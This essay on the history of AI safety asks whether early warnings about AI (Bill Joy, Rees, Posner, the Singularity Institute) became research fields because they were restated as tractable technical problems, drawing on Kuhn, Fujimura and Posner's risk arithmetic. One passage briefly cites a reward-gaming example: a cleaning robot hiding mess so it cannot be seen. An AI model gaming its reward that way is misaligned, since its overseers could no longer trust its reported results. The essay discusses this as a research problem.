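# Why Some Early Warnings About AI Became Research Fields: The Role of Tractable Technical Problems

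## What separates a warning from a field of research

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Companies, universities and non-profits employ people to work on it, and it has its own papers, grants and disputes. The worry is older than the field. In the 2000s, a software entrepreneur, an astronomer, a judge, several groups of roboticists and philosophers, and one small non-profit in San Francisco all argued that future machines could be dangerous or do wrong. They asked for very different things, and their efforts had different results.

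Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, asked the world in 2000 to hold back from developing certain technologies, including AI. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shared much of his fear but rejected his remedy. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce because advanced AI could bring enormous benefits and would give a competitive advantage. They instead wanted "Friendly AI", with benevolent goals that stay in place while it improves itself. So they invited theoretical computer scientists to study programs that rewrite their own code and keep their goals, starting from simplified models already in the literature. They admitted that the institute was too small to do all the work and hoped to "seed"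 research programs for others to carry on.

Governments would have had to act together to give Joy what he wanted, while a single graduate student with the right training could have started on the institute's request immediately. This difference may explain why some early warnings turned into research and others did not.

### The claim in two forms

A research field is a group of people who work on shared questions, build on each other's results, and continue when the founders leave. A tractable problem is a question stated so that someone who did not pose it can start work with the means at hand and can tell whether they have made progress. Two separate claims connect them:

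1. Necessity: a warning about AI becomes a research field only if somebody restates it as a tractable problem.
2. Sufficiency: if somebody restates a warning about AI as a tractable problem, a research field follows.

A single lasting field that grew out of a warning nobody had turned into a tractable problem would refute the claim that such a problem is necessary. The claim that a tractable problem is sufficient fails if somebody posed a workable one and nobody outside their own circle took it up. Most people, if pressed, would probably defend the weaker claim that a tractable problem only raises the odds, which is much harder to refute with a handful of cases.

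Nobody appears to have published either claim about AI safety explicitly. The nearest statement is *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), a post on Google's research blog announcing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical paper that Google researchers wrote with colleagues from OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Olah wrote that possible risks from AI had received plenty of public attention, but that most of the discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and researchers needed to ground it in real machine learning. The paper therefore set out five problems, which Olah illustrated mostly with a cleaning robot. One problem is how to stop a system from gaming its reward, as a robot rewarded for leaving no visible mess might do by covering the mess with something it cannot see through. This restates an old fear, that machines will follow the letter of their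 instructions, in a form that a machine learning researcher can work on. Olah was recommending a course of action to his colleagues, though, and offered no theory of why earlier warnings had or had not led to research.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and credits *Concrete Problems* with having "operationalized" their concerns. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describe thought about existential risk from AI (risk to humanity's survival) as maturing from speculation into a rigorous discipline. Both describe a sequence of events, which doesn't establish that technical problems caused the field to grow. *Mind the Gap* also offers a rival explanation, the heavy influence of effective altruism, a movement that treats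 reducing such risks as a moral priority. The dates do little to settle the question. According to the chronicle *Timeline of AI safety*, *Concrete Problems* appeared in 2016, the same year that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area and began to increase its giving considerably, so the field's growth after 2016 could be attributed to either the problems or the funding.

Some participants acted as if formulating problems mattered. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky describes his next job as writing down a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook. His broader strategy was to gather people who could map out the theoretical problems ahead and to find enough money to fund them. His plan to raise money suggests he did not think that formulating problems was enough to create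 a field.

At least one participant has drawn roughly the opposite lesson. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of twelve years of arguing about AI risk, recalls surprise at how few AI researchers took up safety out of intellectual curiosity, even though it offered the kind of novel, foundational problems scientists usually love. On this account, the wider field became interested when alignment methods (techniques for making a system act on its users' or designers' intentions) turned out to be useful for large language models. If that is right, the sufficiency claim is doubtful, because good problems were available and few researchers took them up. A defender can reply that the problems were interesting but not tractable, since the same memoir calls many of them fundamental, conceptual and still unsolved. One person's recollection can't settle this, but it shows how much the dispute depends on the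 meaning of "tractable", and how easily either side could adjust that meaning after the fact.

Both claims are therefore inferences, and they could easily be wrong.

### What makes a problem tractable

Suppose the parents in an old house worry that the tap water is bad for their children. The question "Is our water safe?" is too vague for anyone to act on. But a testing laboratory can measure the lead in a litre drawn first thing in the morning and compare it with the legal limit, without knowing the family or sharing its worry. If a plumber replaces the old pipe, a second sample will show whether the lead level fell. The question about lead is narrower than the original one, because water can be free of lead and still make people ill.

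In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn described most scientific work as solving puzzles. People who work on a puzzle have good reason to expect that it has a solution, and they share rules about what would count as a solution and which steps may lead to it. Whether a problem is a puzzle does not depend on its importance, and Kuhn thought that pressing problems such as curing cancer and securing a lasting peace might not be puzzles. He suspected that science seems to move fast partly because scientists pick problems that only their own lack of ingenuity should keep them from solving. He also thought this habit could cut a scientific community off from socially important problems that it cannot state with its concepts and instruments.

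Kuhn later used the same idea to explain why astrology was never a science. Many astrologers' predictions failed, but a failure could have so many causes, most of them outside the astrologer's knowledge or control, that it gave other astrologers nothing to work on. Someone who warns of a distant catastrophe can end up in a similar position. Before the catastrophe happens, they can repeat the warning or change the date, but a sympathetic colleague has no experiment to run and no theorem to prove.

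Kuhn was mainly describing communities that already share methods and model solutions, so he is less helpful on a subject that lacks them. Joan Fujimura, a sociologist of science, studied how researchers arrive at workable problems in cancer research, a field Kuhn had used for an example of a problem that is not a puzzle. In a 1987 article she called workable problems "do-able". *From 'making lists' to conducting 'well-rounded' studies* summarises her account as saying that researchers make a problem do-able by aligning three levels of work: the experiment, the laboratory and the "social world".

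At the level of the experiment, researchers must break the problem into tasks specific enough to carry out. At the level of the laboratory, they need the staff, skills, instruments and time for those tasks. At the level of the social world, they need the cooperation of others, such as funders who will pay for the work and colleagues who think the results are worth having. *Changing publication practices and the typification of the journal article* explains that each level can fail in its own ways. Research is unpredictable, teaching and tenure rules compete for a scientist's time, and journals or funders may not care. Even a well-designed experiment is not do-able if the scientist's laboratory lacks the equipment or others in the field consider the question a waste of money.

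A year later Fujimura (1988), in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, followed one theory through all three levels. The oncogene theory holds that cancer begins when certain normal genes turn into cancer genes. Until the mid-1970s researchers had no techniques for testing theories of cancer at the molecular level. Then molecular biologists learned to cut, copy and read DNA, and over the next few years turned these techniques into standard kits and recipes. The biologist Walter Gilbert reported that a student with no experience of reading DNA had read about 1,000 units of it in seven months. Proponents of the theory also gave their tools away. One laboratory received so many requests for its probes (prepared pieces of DNA used to find a gene) that a technician spent all day making and posting them.

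Fujimura argues that these proponents succeeded because their questions met three conditions: other scientists could investigate them with the new techniques, existing laboratories had the resources or could import them fairly easily, and the answers would satisfy audiences that mattered. The US National Institutes of Health counted 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983. By 1987 it was funding 648, worth $103.2 million.

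Fujimura's do-able problem is broader than a tractable problem as defined above, because her condition about audiences covers money and reputation. If a problem counted as tractable only once funders and colleagues liked it, the sufficiency claim would be close to true by definition, and nobody could show that funding was the real cause. So tractability has to cover only the experiment and the laboratory, with approval from the social world treated as a possible separate cause. Tractability also has to be judged by what an outsider could have done when the problem appeared in print. Otherwise one could pick any flourishing field and declare that the problem its members work on had been tractable all along.

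The Singularity Institute may illustrate the gap between having problems that outsiders can work on and having academics who will reward that work. In a post that begins *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor...*, a critic asked how the institute meant to recruit through professors when "essentially no academics" believed that it was producing high-quality research. This was one unfriendly critic's impression, but if it was roughly accurate, an outsider could have started work on the institute's problems and still found no adviser or hiring committee willing to reward the result.

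The choice of problem can widen or narrow such a gap. In its technical research agenda, MIRI deliberately kept to "uncrowded domains". It left out program verification, the use of proofs to show that software does what it should, mainly because an active community was already studying it. Olah, by contrast, was reassured that machine learning researchers had already thought quite a bit about most of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*. MIRI's policy makes sense for a small group that wants each researcher to add something nobody else would. By Fujimura's conditions, however, the policy should also attract researchers more slowly, because few existing laboratories have the skills or the audience for a subject that nobody works on.

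### How to tell whether an effort lasted

"Lasted" needs a definition as well. Four tests can decide how far an effort persisted:

- People: researchers who had no part in the original effort take up the subject, and some of them stay.
- Publications: papers keep appearing, and their authors build on earlier ones.
- Funding: somebody keeps paying for the work after the first grant or the first patron.
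- Questions: the people, papers and money still serve the questions that the effort began with.

The tests for people, publications and funding are based on the kinds of evidence Fujimura used to show the growth of oncogene research. She found that by 1984 researchers were joining mainly because so many others already had, so late growth of this kind is good evidence that a field exists but poor evidence of what started it.

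The test for questions is included because a field can keep its name while its subject changes. The essay *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, by a long-time member of the community that worries about human extinction from AI, argues that people adopted the label "AI safety" around 2015 to make that worry respectable by grouping it with problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Conferences and grants under the wider label could multiply while work on the original question stood still. There is some sign that the question did fade from view. The preface to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), published four years after *Concrete Problems*, says that no technical research agenda known to its authors explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length.

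This is also the hardest of the tests to apply. A researcher who stops a robot from gaming its reward may be pursuing the question that worried Yudkowsky or a different one that resembles it, and people in the field would not all agree on which. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* calls the central problem "ill-defined" and describes organisations that work from very different formulations of it. This is hard to reconcile with any version of the necessity claim that requires one agreed problem, but it is compatible with a version that requires only several workable pieces. That is why the claim above refers to *a* tractable problem and not *the* problem.

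Media attention is not one of the tests, because an idea can get wide press coverage without changing what anyone works on. Olah complained of roughly this in 2016. Fujimura counts interviews and articles in the popular press among the ways oncogene researchers promoted their theory, so publicity may help cause a field's growth and is a bad measure of it. Serious organising can also happen without publicity. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) set out to identify promising research directions, and its scientific committee included the founders of the AI company DeepMind and the two people who wrote the standard AI textbook. The organisers kept journalists out so that people could speak candidly.

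The main comparison is among five efforts from the 2000s, chosen because they addressed the same broad subject but proposed very different remedies. Joy wanted people to give up dangerous research. The astronomer Martin Rees and the judge Richard Posner wanted governments and scientists to manage catastrophic risks. Roboethics offered rules for the people who build robots, machine ethics tried to build programs that make moral judgements, and the Friendly AI program posed technical problems. Five cases chosen for contrast could refute either claim but could not prove one.

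## Bill Joy's proposal to give up dangerous research

In April 2000, *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in which Bill Joy asked scientists and engineers to stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He called this "relinquishment". Joy was an unlikely person to propose it, since he was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had led the design of the Berkeley version of Unix, an operating system that many universities used for research. Markoff (2000) noted in a news report on the essay that such warnings had mostly come from social critics and from scientists outside the mainstream.

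The essay grew out of a short talk that Joy gave to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999. He already described most of the dangers in the talk, which the academy later printed as *Technology and humanity reach crossroads*. At that point he asked only for a discussion of what humanity wanted to become, but by the following spring he was asking people to give up research.

### How the argument runs

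Joy began with the speed of computing, estimating that by 2030 people would be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 (quoted in Dixon 2000, *Manifest Technology*). He also thought that genetics and materials science were becoming work done on computers. As that happened, he told Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, the barrier to making dangerous things would become very low and finally disappear.

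Joy worried about three technologies. Genetic engineering might let someone design a disease that kills widely but selectively, which he called a "white plague" after a novel by Frank Herbert. Nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, might produce tiny machines that copy themselves without limit and destroy the living world, a scenario known as "gray goo". Robotics might lead to superintelligent machines that reproduce and compete with people for resources. AI was only one part of his subject, and in later interviews he talked about engineered diseases more often than robots.

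All three technologies could produce things that copy themselves. Joy used the flu to explain the danger. A bomb has to be made in a factory and set off by somebody, but a flu virus copies itself in each person it infects and spreads to others. The harm can therefore grow far beyond the original act, and whoever released the virus cannot call it back.

Joy compared these technologies with nuclear weapons. A country that wants a bomb needs uranium or plutonium and large plants to refine it. Joy argued that the new technologies would need no rare materials or large facilities, so knowledge alone would be enough to use them, and anyone can copy knowledge. In an interview for Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), he said that it would be difficult but conceivable to manage many companies with the power to cause a disaster, but inconceivable to manage every person in the world.

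Joy thought that attackers had the advantage, even if better technology also improved defences, because a defence has to be perfect. Protection against engineered viruses would have to stop every one, including viruses nobody had seen before.

Joy based the last step of his argument on the history of the atomic bomb, which physicists built and which led to an arms race. The Pugwash conferences, where scientists discuss arms control, began only in 1957, which Joy considered about 15 years too late. He wanted the people working on the new technologies to face their responsibility earlier, and he concluded that relinquishment was the only realistic alternative. He cited the US government's decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. He thought that verifying compliance would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics. Later calls to halt AI development have also faced the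 problem of verification.

The precedent doesn't fit Joy's argument very well. The US government ended its own weapons programme, whereas Joy mainly feared people outside any government's control, using tools that companies sell for legitimate purposes. If he was right that knowledge alone is enough to cause harm, then much of the danger would remain even if one government, or most scientists, gave up the research.

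### What his critics said

The inventor Ray Kurzweil had helped alert Joy to these dangers, and he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. In *Promise and Peril*, however, Kurzweil (2000) objected to Joy's remedy. He argued that nobody could give up nanotechnology as a whole, because it resulted from a trend towards smaller parts across all of technology, and many separate projects were pursuing it. Giving up genetic engineering would deprive cancer patients of future treatments. A ban would also push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on it.

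Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers give up particular designs but keep working in the field. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had proposed a guideline against building anything that can copy itself in a natural environment. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle had suggested a "broadcast architecture", in which replicating machines do not carry the instructions for copying themselves and must fetch them from a secure central server. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, surveillance and technical defences. He took some comfort from computer viruses, which copy themselves and are released all the time. He estimated that their damage was worth less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit of computers and networks.

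An average of this kind is a poor guide to the rare, enormous disaster that Joy had in mind. Kurzweil expected societies to respond far more forcefully to something lethal, and they probably would, but the response might come after the first release. Joy read the same example differently, telling Reiss (2003) in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* that only luck had kept anyone from sending out a virus that erased people's disk drives.

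The philosopher Max More was harsher. He ran the Extropy Institute, a group that wanted people to use technology to overcome their biological limits, and in its *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) he called relinquishment both unworkable and unethical. He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military benefits, and that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even though they are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He also argued that if only some people held back, the responsible ones would be disarming themselves.

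More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the best bet because belief means giving up little and disbelief risks losing everything. Relinquishment would be the right choice if it greatly reduced the chance of extinction and did little harm. More thought it would meet neither condition, because it had practically no chance of success and billions of people would go on dying of diseases that the forbidden research might cure. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster, along with defences against them, and he wanted people to merge with intelligent machines so that the two never became rivals.

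Whether faster development is safer depends largely on whether defenders can keep up with attackers. More assumed they could if they had the most advanced knowledge, while Joy thought they could not. Both relied on analogies. More conceded that runaway AI had received less attention than nanotechnology, and he asked for more thought about ways to limit it, but he didn't say what that work would involve.

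A third reply came from John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher in social and cultural studies at Berkeley. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they accused Joy of "tunnel vision" for looking at technology and leaving out society. In the 1950s, futurists had predicted a small nuclear plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and arms treaties then greatly slowed nuclear development. In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), Brown and Duguid added that experts in 1974 had still expected some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, when there were about 100. Genetically modified crops had also looked unstoppable until consumers boycotted them and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds.

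These examples are less reassuring than they look, because Joy was worried about technologies that a few people could use in private. Regulators can inspect a reactor and shoppers can refuse to buy a food, but inspections and boycotts have much less effect on private use. Brown and Duguid's scepticism about robots also looks mistaken now. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from building a machine with the linguistic competence of a five-year-old.

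Brown and Duguid's criticism of Joy's remedy was stronger. Having individual scientists refuse to do dangerous work looked weak next to the threat he described. They argued that Joy, like Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation, and H. G. Wells, who feared that technology would crush society, knew how to sound an alarm but had thought little about how to respond to it. They meant this partly as praise, because they believed such alarms had helped society avoid the predicted futures.

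The scientists whose cooperation Joy needed were mostly unpersuaded. Salon reported that about 1,000 people competed for space at a Stanford debate, where the audience liked his call for limits but his fellow scientists were unconvinced. *Bill Joy again*, a news report on a later public forum, says James Heath, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of California, told Joy that "nanobots" were science fiction. At the same event, Ken Culver of the drug company Novartis asked whether people really wanted to give up understanding the human genome because of a speculative theory.

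### Joy's answers

Joy conceded very little. A few weeks after the essay appeared, he told Salon that nobody had allayed his fears. The roboticist Hans Moravec had argued that people should be proud to create machines that would replace them as a higher form of evolution. Joy replied that societies don't have to accept whatever evolution or the market produces. They had designed constitutions and paid for social safety nets, and they could choose here too. But he admitted that the world was "a very long way from any prospect of any action".

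Some of the hostility had little to do with Joy's argument. He had quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed people with mail bombs in a campaign against industrial society. The Register (2000) noted that sensationalists had seized on the quotation, although Joy's thesis was about future technology. Joy later complained that people who read the essay online could not easily tell his words from Kaczynski's.

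By December 2003 he had a fuller answer. He told Reiss that very few of the criticisms were well considered, and that the most interesting ones were about what needed to be done. He had left solutions out of the essay because they would have made it less striking. Soon after the essay appeared, he published a short list of suggestions in the *Washington Post*, which he wished had received more attention. He said that scientists should police themselves, perhaps with a version of the Hippocratic oath, and that international organisations should promote ethical conduct. He didn't want governments to run the effort.

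Reiss asked what would make scientists accept being told what to do. Joy answered, "Catastrophe." If he was right, scientists would accept his remedy only after the kind of event it was supposed to prevent.

### What a reader could do the next morning

A molecular biologist who agreed with Joy's essay could refuse to work on dangerous projects, but she would first have to decide which projects were dangerous. Joy thought that genetic engineers were doing "really good stuff", and he did not specify which of their research they should give up. Dixon remarked at the time that Joy offered few practical approaches beyond relinquishment itself.

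A researcher who wanted to study the danger instead would have found no question to start on. She could refuse to do the research immediately, but she couldn't tell whether her refusal had made anyone safer, because somebody else might do the same work. Refusal therefore fails half of the definition of a tractable problem.

A funder could have withheld grants from whole fields, but that would have sacrificed the medicines along with the weapons. A legislator would have had even less to act on. Joy suggested one legal idea to Salon, a secret patent that would let a company keep its rights to work on a virus without publishing the details, but immediately added that it might make things worse and that it sounded like Kafka. He was also inconsistent about whom a law should restrain. He told Salon that he wasn't worried about commercial companies and was afraid of "crazy people", but he told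 Walker that he was more concerned about a normal business venture going disastrously wrong in ways no one foresaw. A law aimed at dangerous individuals would restrict access to tools and information, while a law aimed at careless companies would require testing and inspection.

In 2000 Joy was working on a tractable technical problem, how to make software more reliable. He believed that reliability helped defenders more than attackers, since an attacker needs to find only one faulty system. Other programmers could have joined that work and counted how often the software failed. But Joy kept it separate from his warning because he did not think that most of the problems had "technical fixes" and expected the answers to be ethical and political. The Singularity Institute disagreed with him about this.

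The broadcast architecture that Kurzweil described was probably the closest the exchange came to a research question. An engineer can ask whether a machine that depends on a server to copy itself could ever do so without one. But, as Brown and Duguid wrote, this kind of nanotechnology was still almost wholly on the drawing board, so nobody could build such a machine and test it.

Joy could still be right. If the danger is political, a well-defined technical problem could distract people from it. Governments can also ban something successfully without creating a field of research.

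### What Joy did next

At first Joy campaigned hard. According to Dixon, he gave talks or published follow-up articles at least once a week in the months after the essay. Karin (2000) mentions forums at the Aspen Institute and an interview on CNN. Resurgence's *Author Profile* lists another article, "Forfeiting the Future", from autumn 2001. In September 2003, a week after he stepped down from Sun, he was still discussing the subject on the radio, in WBUR's *The Future of Technology* (2003).

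When Joy left Sun, ADTmag described him as the author of a forthcoming book with the same title as the essay. Three months later he told Reiss that he had written two manuscripts and was holding off. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought people no longer needed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The second was meant to say what should be done, but he was not satisfied with his prescriptions. The book seems never to have come out. Because Joy had more than three years, plenty of money and access to almost anyone he wanted to consult, his dissatisfaction is some of the best evidence that the missing step was hard to supply.

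His message was also changing. He told Reiss that he stood by everything he had written, but he now spoke of giving "the good guys a head start", which is closer to More's position than to relinquishment. In *Bill Joy today*, a commenter for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, approved of the new phrase. Danaylov (2010), in *Bill Joy At TED*, described a later talk as more even-handed, with the message that people should proceed with caution and could steer the future.

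In 2005 Joy became a partner at Kleiner Perkins, a venture capital firm. By 2011 the firm had invested in 50 or 60 companies working on sustainability, and Joy was looking for radically better batteries and for renewable energy cheaper than coal. He explained the move in *Oral History of Bill Joy* (Bochannek, 2011), saying that climate change was a danger whose "solution side" he could work on, while he was not very good at policy and found it depressing. In 2006 Kleiner Perkins also announced a $200 million fund for pandemic and biodefence companies. The fund addressed a danger closer to his original fear, but it paid for defences, as his critics had recommended.

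Joy's proposal does poorly on the tests for whether a warning lasted. Joy sent the essay to a few hundred senior people at Sun and received about 25 replies, all supportive. Yet no lasting group seems to have formed to work out how relinquishment would operate, and Joy himself moved to other work. The publications were mainly replies to him, and they tapered off once people had taken their positions. There is no sign that anyone funded research on relinquishment. Years later, campaigns about AI again raised the question of whether to stop a dangerous technology, though this looks more like a revival than a continuation.

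This outcome fits the claim that a warning needs a tractable problem to become a field, but it is weak evidence because Joy also founded no organisation and recruited no students, and either omission might explain the result equally well. The case is stronger evidence against publicity as an explanation for why warnings become fields, since few people who have warned about technology have had as much fame, press coverage and access to powerful people as Joy.

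### Two forecasters who stayed in the laboratory

Kevin Warwick and Hugo de Garis made more dramatic forecasts than Joy in the same period, and both kept doing technical research. Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, predicted in *March of the Machines* (1997) that machines more intelligent than people would dominate them. Like More, he proposed upgrading people in response. In 1998 he had a radio chip implanted in his arm so that doors in his department opened as he approached. In 2002 surgeons connected an array of 100 electrodes to a nerve in the same arm, and he used the signals to move a robotic hand.

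Many other researchers have worked on connecting nerves to electronics, but mostly to help people who are paralysed or have lost a limb, and few are trying to keep humanity ahead of its machines. Elon Musk later gave a reason much like Warwick's for founding the implant company Neuralink, but its first patients were paralysed people who wanted to control a computer. Warwick's experiments therefore belong to a field that lasted, but his warning had little to do with its growth.

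De Garis, an Australian computer scientist, forecast in *The Artilect War* (2005) that billions of people would die late in this century in a war between those who wanted to build godlike machines, which he called "artilects", and those who wanted to stop them. He was meanwhile trying to build artificial brains. In Japan and then in Belgium, he worked on a special-purpose computer that evolved small neural networks by trial and selection, and he hoped to combine thousands of them into a brain for a robot kitten. He said he was torn but, on balance, sided with the builders. His forecast encouraged readers to choose a side as well, and no research group appears to have studied how to prevent the war.

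## Martin Rees and Richard Posner on managing catastrophic risk

Joy wanted scientists to police themselves. Martin Rees and Richard Posner, who wrote about the subject soon after him, thought governments would have to do more. Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist with the honorary title of Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century* in 2003 (*Our Final Hour* in the United States). Posner, an American appeals judge known for applying economics to law, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. Both listed intelligent machines among many other dangers and discussed them only briefly.

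### AI in the two books

Rees gave present civilisation about even odds of surviving the century. The interview site Emerj later reported this as the odds that human beings would survive, which is a much stronger claim. His main fear resembled Joy's. He wrote in his foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that millions of people would soon have expertise in biology and computing, and that a lone fanatic could start a disaster that spread worldwide.

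AI fills only a few pages of Martin Rees's *Our Final Hour*, which is 228 pages long according to *End of the world?*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology. The five-page foreword has three sentences on AI, in which Rees asks readers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas on the fringe of science fiction. He proposes no remedy specific to AI. For catastrophes in general, he recommends multiplying the probability of a loss by its size, as people do when they buy insurance.

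MIRI's *Richard Posner on AI Dangers* quotes Posner as expecting robots to match and then exceed human intelligence within decades. He thought they might have as little regard for people as people have for chimpanzees, and that they could be destructive without being conscious. MIRI concludes that he reached these views independently, since he seems to have read Kurzweil but not Joy, Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

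Parson (2007) explains in *The Big One*, a review in an economics journal, that Posner analysed four dangers in detail: asteroids, accidents in particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. Posner quickly dismissed superintelligent machines because they would need decades of further science. For scientific accidents in general, including those involving AI, he suggested that slowing down technology might be the right response.

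In *Catastrophe*, Peter (2005), a blogger and investor, was disappointed that Posner had little to say about AI. He guessed that this was because AI was "more of an engineering problem", which better laws were unlikely to solve. Posner came close to the engineering problem when he wrote that robots might turn on their creators "unless carefully programmed". But he didn't ask what careful programming would involve, so a programmer who read the book would have found no technical problem to work on.

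Posner aimed his remedies at lawyers and officials. In *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, his chapter on reform, he called for more judges and lawyers who are as comfortable with science as antitrust lawyers are with economics. He also proposed a centre to assess catastrophic risks and considered a special court for scientific questions. He disagreed with Joy about who should control science. Hemel, in *The End of the World As We Know It?*, quotes Posner's view that "social control of science cannot be left to the scientists".

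Yet Posner gave good reasons to expect governments to fail. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, he pointed out that a disaster that strikes once a century will probably not strike during a politician's term. Busy officials ignore risks below some threshold, and small countries wait for large ones to pay.

### Putting a price on extinction

Posner hoped that arithmetic would make catastrophic risks harder to ignore. His method starts with what people pay to avoid small chances of death. Someone who would pay $70 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying values their life, in the economists' sense, at $70 divided by 0.00001, or $7 million, which was the median estimate for American workers in their prime.

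For risks smaller than one in a million, Posner cut the value of a life about a hundredfold, to $50,000, on the grounds that people tend to ignore tiny probabilities. Parson considered this Posner's strangest proposal, because people often overestimate a small risk if it is unfamiliar or frightening. The cut at least makes Posner's conclusions cautious, since any precaution justified at the lower value would also be justified at the ordinary one.

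Posner estimated the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. He valued each life at $50,000 and counted 12 billion lives, double the roughly 6 billion people then alive, to allow for people who would never be born. Multiplying this loss by a danger's yearly probability gives the expected yearly cost, which a government can compare with the cost of prevention.

When nobody knew a disaster's probability, Posner divided what a government spends on preventing it by what it would cost, which gives the probability that the spending implies. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on finding dangerous asteroids. According to Parson, Posner put the cost of a two-kilometre asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion, using $2 million per life because this risk is above his one-in-a-million threshold. The spending would make sense if such a strike had a yearly probability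 of about 1 in 800 million. The estimated probability was about 1 in 250,000, so the government was probably spending far too little.

Posner warned that this result is only a clue. If $2 billion a year cuts the chance of a terrible biological attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the remaining danger could still have an expected cost of $100 billion, and another $2 billion might not reduce it at all. Deciding how much to spend on a danger requires knowing how much the money would reduce it, as well as how large it is.

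### The particle accelerator

Posner's best-known example came from Rees. In 2000, Brookhaven National Laboratory opened the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes atomic nuclei together. A few physicists had asked whether a collision might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that converts whatever it touches into more of itself. In the worst case, it would shrink the Earth to a dense ball about 100 metres across. Rees considered this exceedingly unlikely, but he did not think even a 1 in 500 million chance per year was negligible for an event that would kill everyone.

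Posner's figures were:

- Building the collider cost $600 million.
- Running it would cost $130 million a year for ten years.
- The research would be worth $250 million a year, which he called a "wild guess".
- The yearly probability of disaster was 1 in 10 million, between an estimate of 1 in 500 million and an upper limit of about 1 in 5 million.

One ten-millionth of $600 trillion is $60 million, so the expected cost of extinction is $60 million a year, or $600 million over ten years. Over the same period, the research would bring in $2.5 billion, while building and running the collider would cost $1.9 billion. The expected cost of extinction exactly cancels the $600 million surplus. In his own analysis, Posner also discounted future sums at 3 percent a year. By Parson's account, this gave the collider a surplus of $400 million before counting the risk of extinction and a loss of $100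 million after.

Small changes in the inputs reverse the result. At a yearly probability of 1 in 500 million, the extinction risk costs only $10 million over the life of the project, and the collider's benefits easily exceed its costs. Parson points out that if the research is worth $200 million a year, the project fails the cost-benefit test even without counting the extinction risk. The laboratory's own assessors put the upper limit on the yearly risk anywhere from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion, depending on their assumptions.

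Physicists at Harvard told Hemel that the true risk was zero or close to it, because cosmic rays have struck the Moon with great energy for billions of years without destroying it. Posner countered that a cosmic ray hits a stationary target and scatters the pieces, whereas the collider's beams meet head on, so their debris might be more likely to clump. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2000) had already challenged the official limits by restating them as expected deaths, which makes them sound much less comfortable. With 6 billion people alive, a yearly chance of 1 in 5 million amounts to 1,200 expected deaths a year.

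Critics of Posner's method were probably right that it settles very little here. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, thought the book refuted itself. According to the Center for Effective Government's account of her review, Posner described the limits of cost-benefit analysis convincingly and then clung to it anyway. But physicists could at least use evidence to argue about the collider, because the Moon had in effect been exposed to a similar experiment for 4.5 billion years.

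### The same sum for AI

No such record exists for superintelligent machines. The table applies Posner's method to them for a loss of 12 billion lives, using two of the values he placed on a life.

| Yearly probability of extinction | Expected yearly cost at $50,000 per life | Expected yearly cost at $2 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $60 million | $2.4 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $600 million | $24 billion |
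| 1 in 10,000 | $60 billion | $2.4 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | $6 trillion | $240 trillion |

People who work on AI disagree about the probability by more than the range this table covers, since some put it near zero. The figures in the top row would justify a modest research programme, while the bottom right-hand figure is about three times the size of the world economy in 2020. Posner's discount for tiny risks makes the expected cost even more sensitive to the probability. A tiny increase past one in a million raises the price of a life from $50,000 to $2 million, and the expected cost from $600 million to $24 billion.

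Working backwards from government spending to the implied probability of an AI catastrophe doesn't help either. Governments were spending practically nothing on preventing one in 2004, so dividing that spending by the potential loss gives a probability close to zero. That result reflects government spending and is no measure of the danger.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio later tried to break the probability of catastrophe into parts by listing several statements that would all have to be true for one to happen, and showing how to combine their probabilities. Since nobody knows those probabilities for sure, he suggested polling experts and averaging their answers. Splitting up the estimate makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but a poll still measures opinion. Posner had noticed a related difficulty. According to *Thinking about the indeterminate* in Issues in Science and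 Technology, he thought people struggle to take a danger seriously when there is no historical record of how often it happens.

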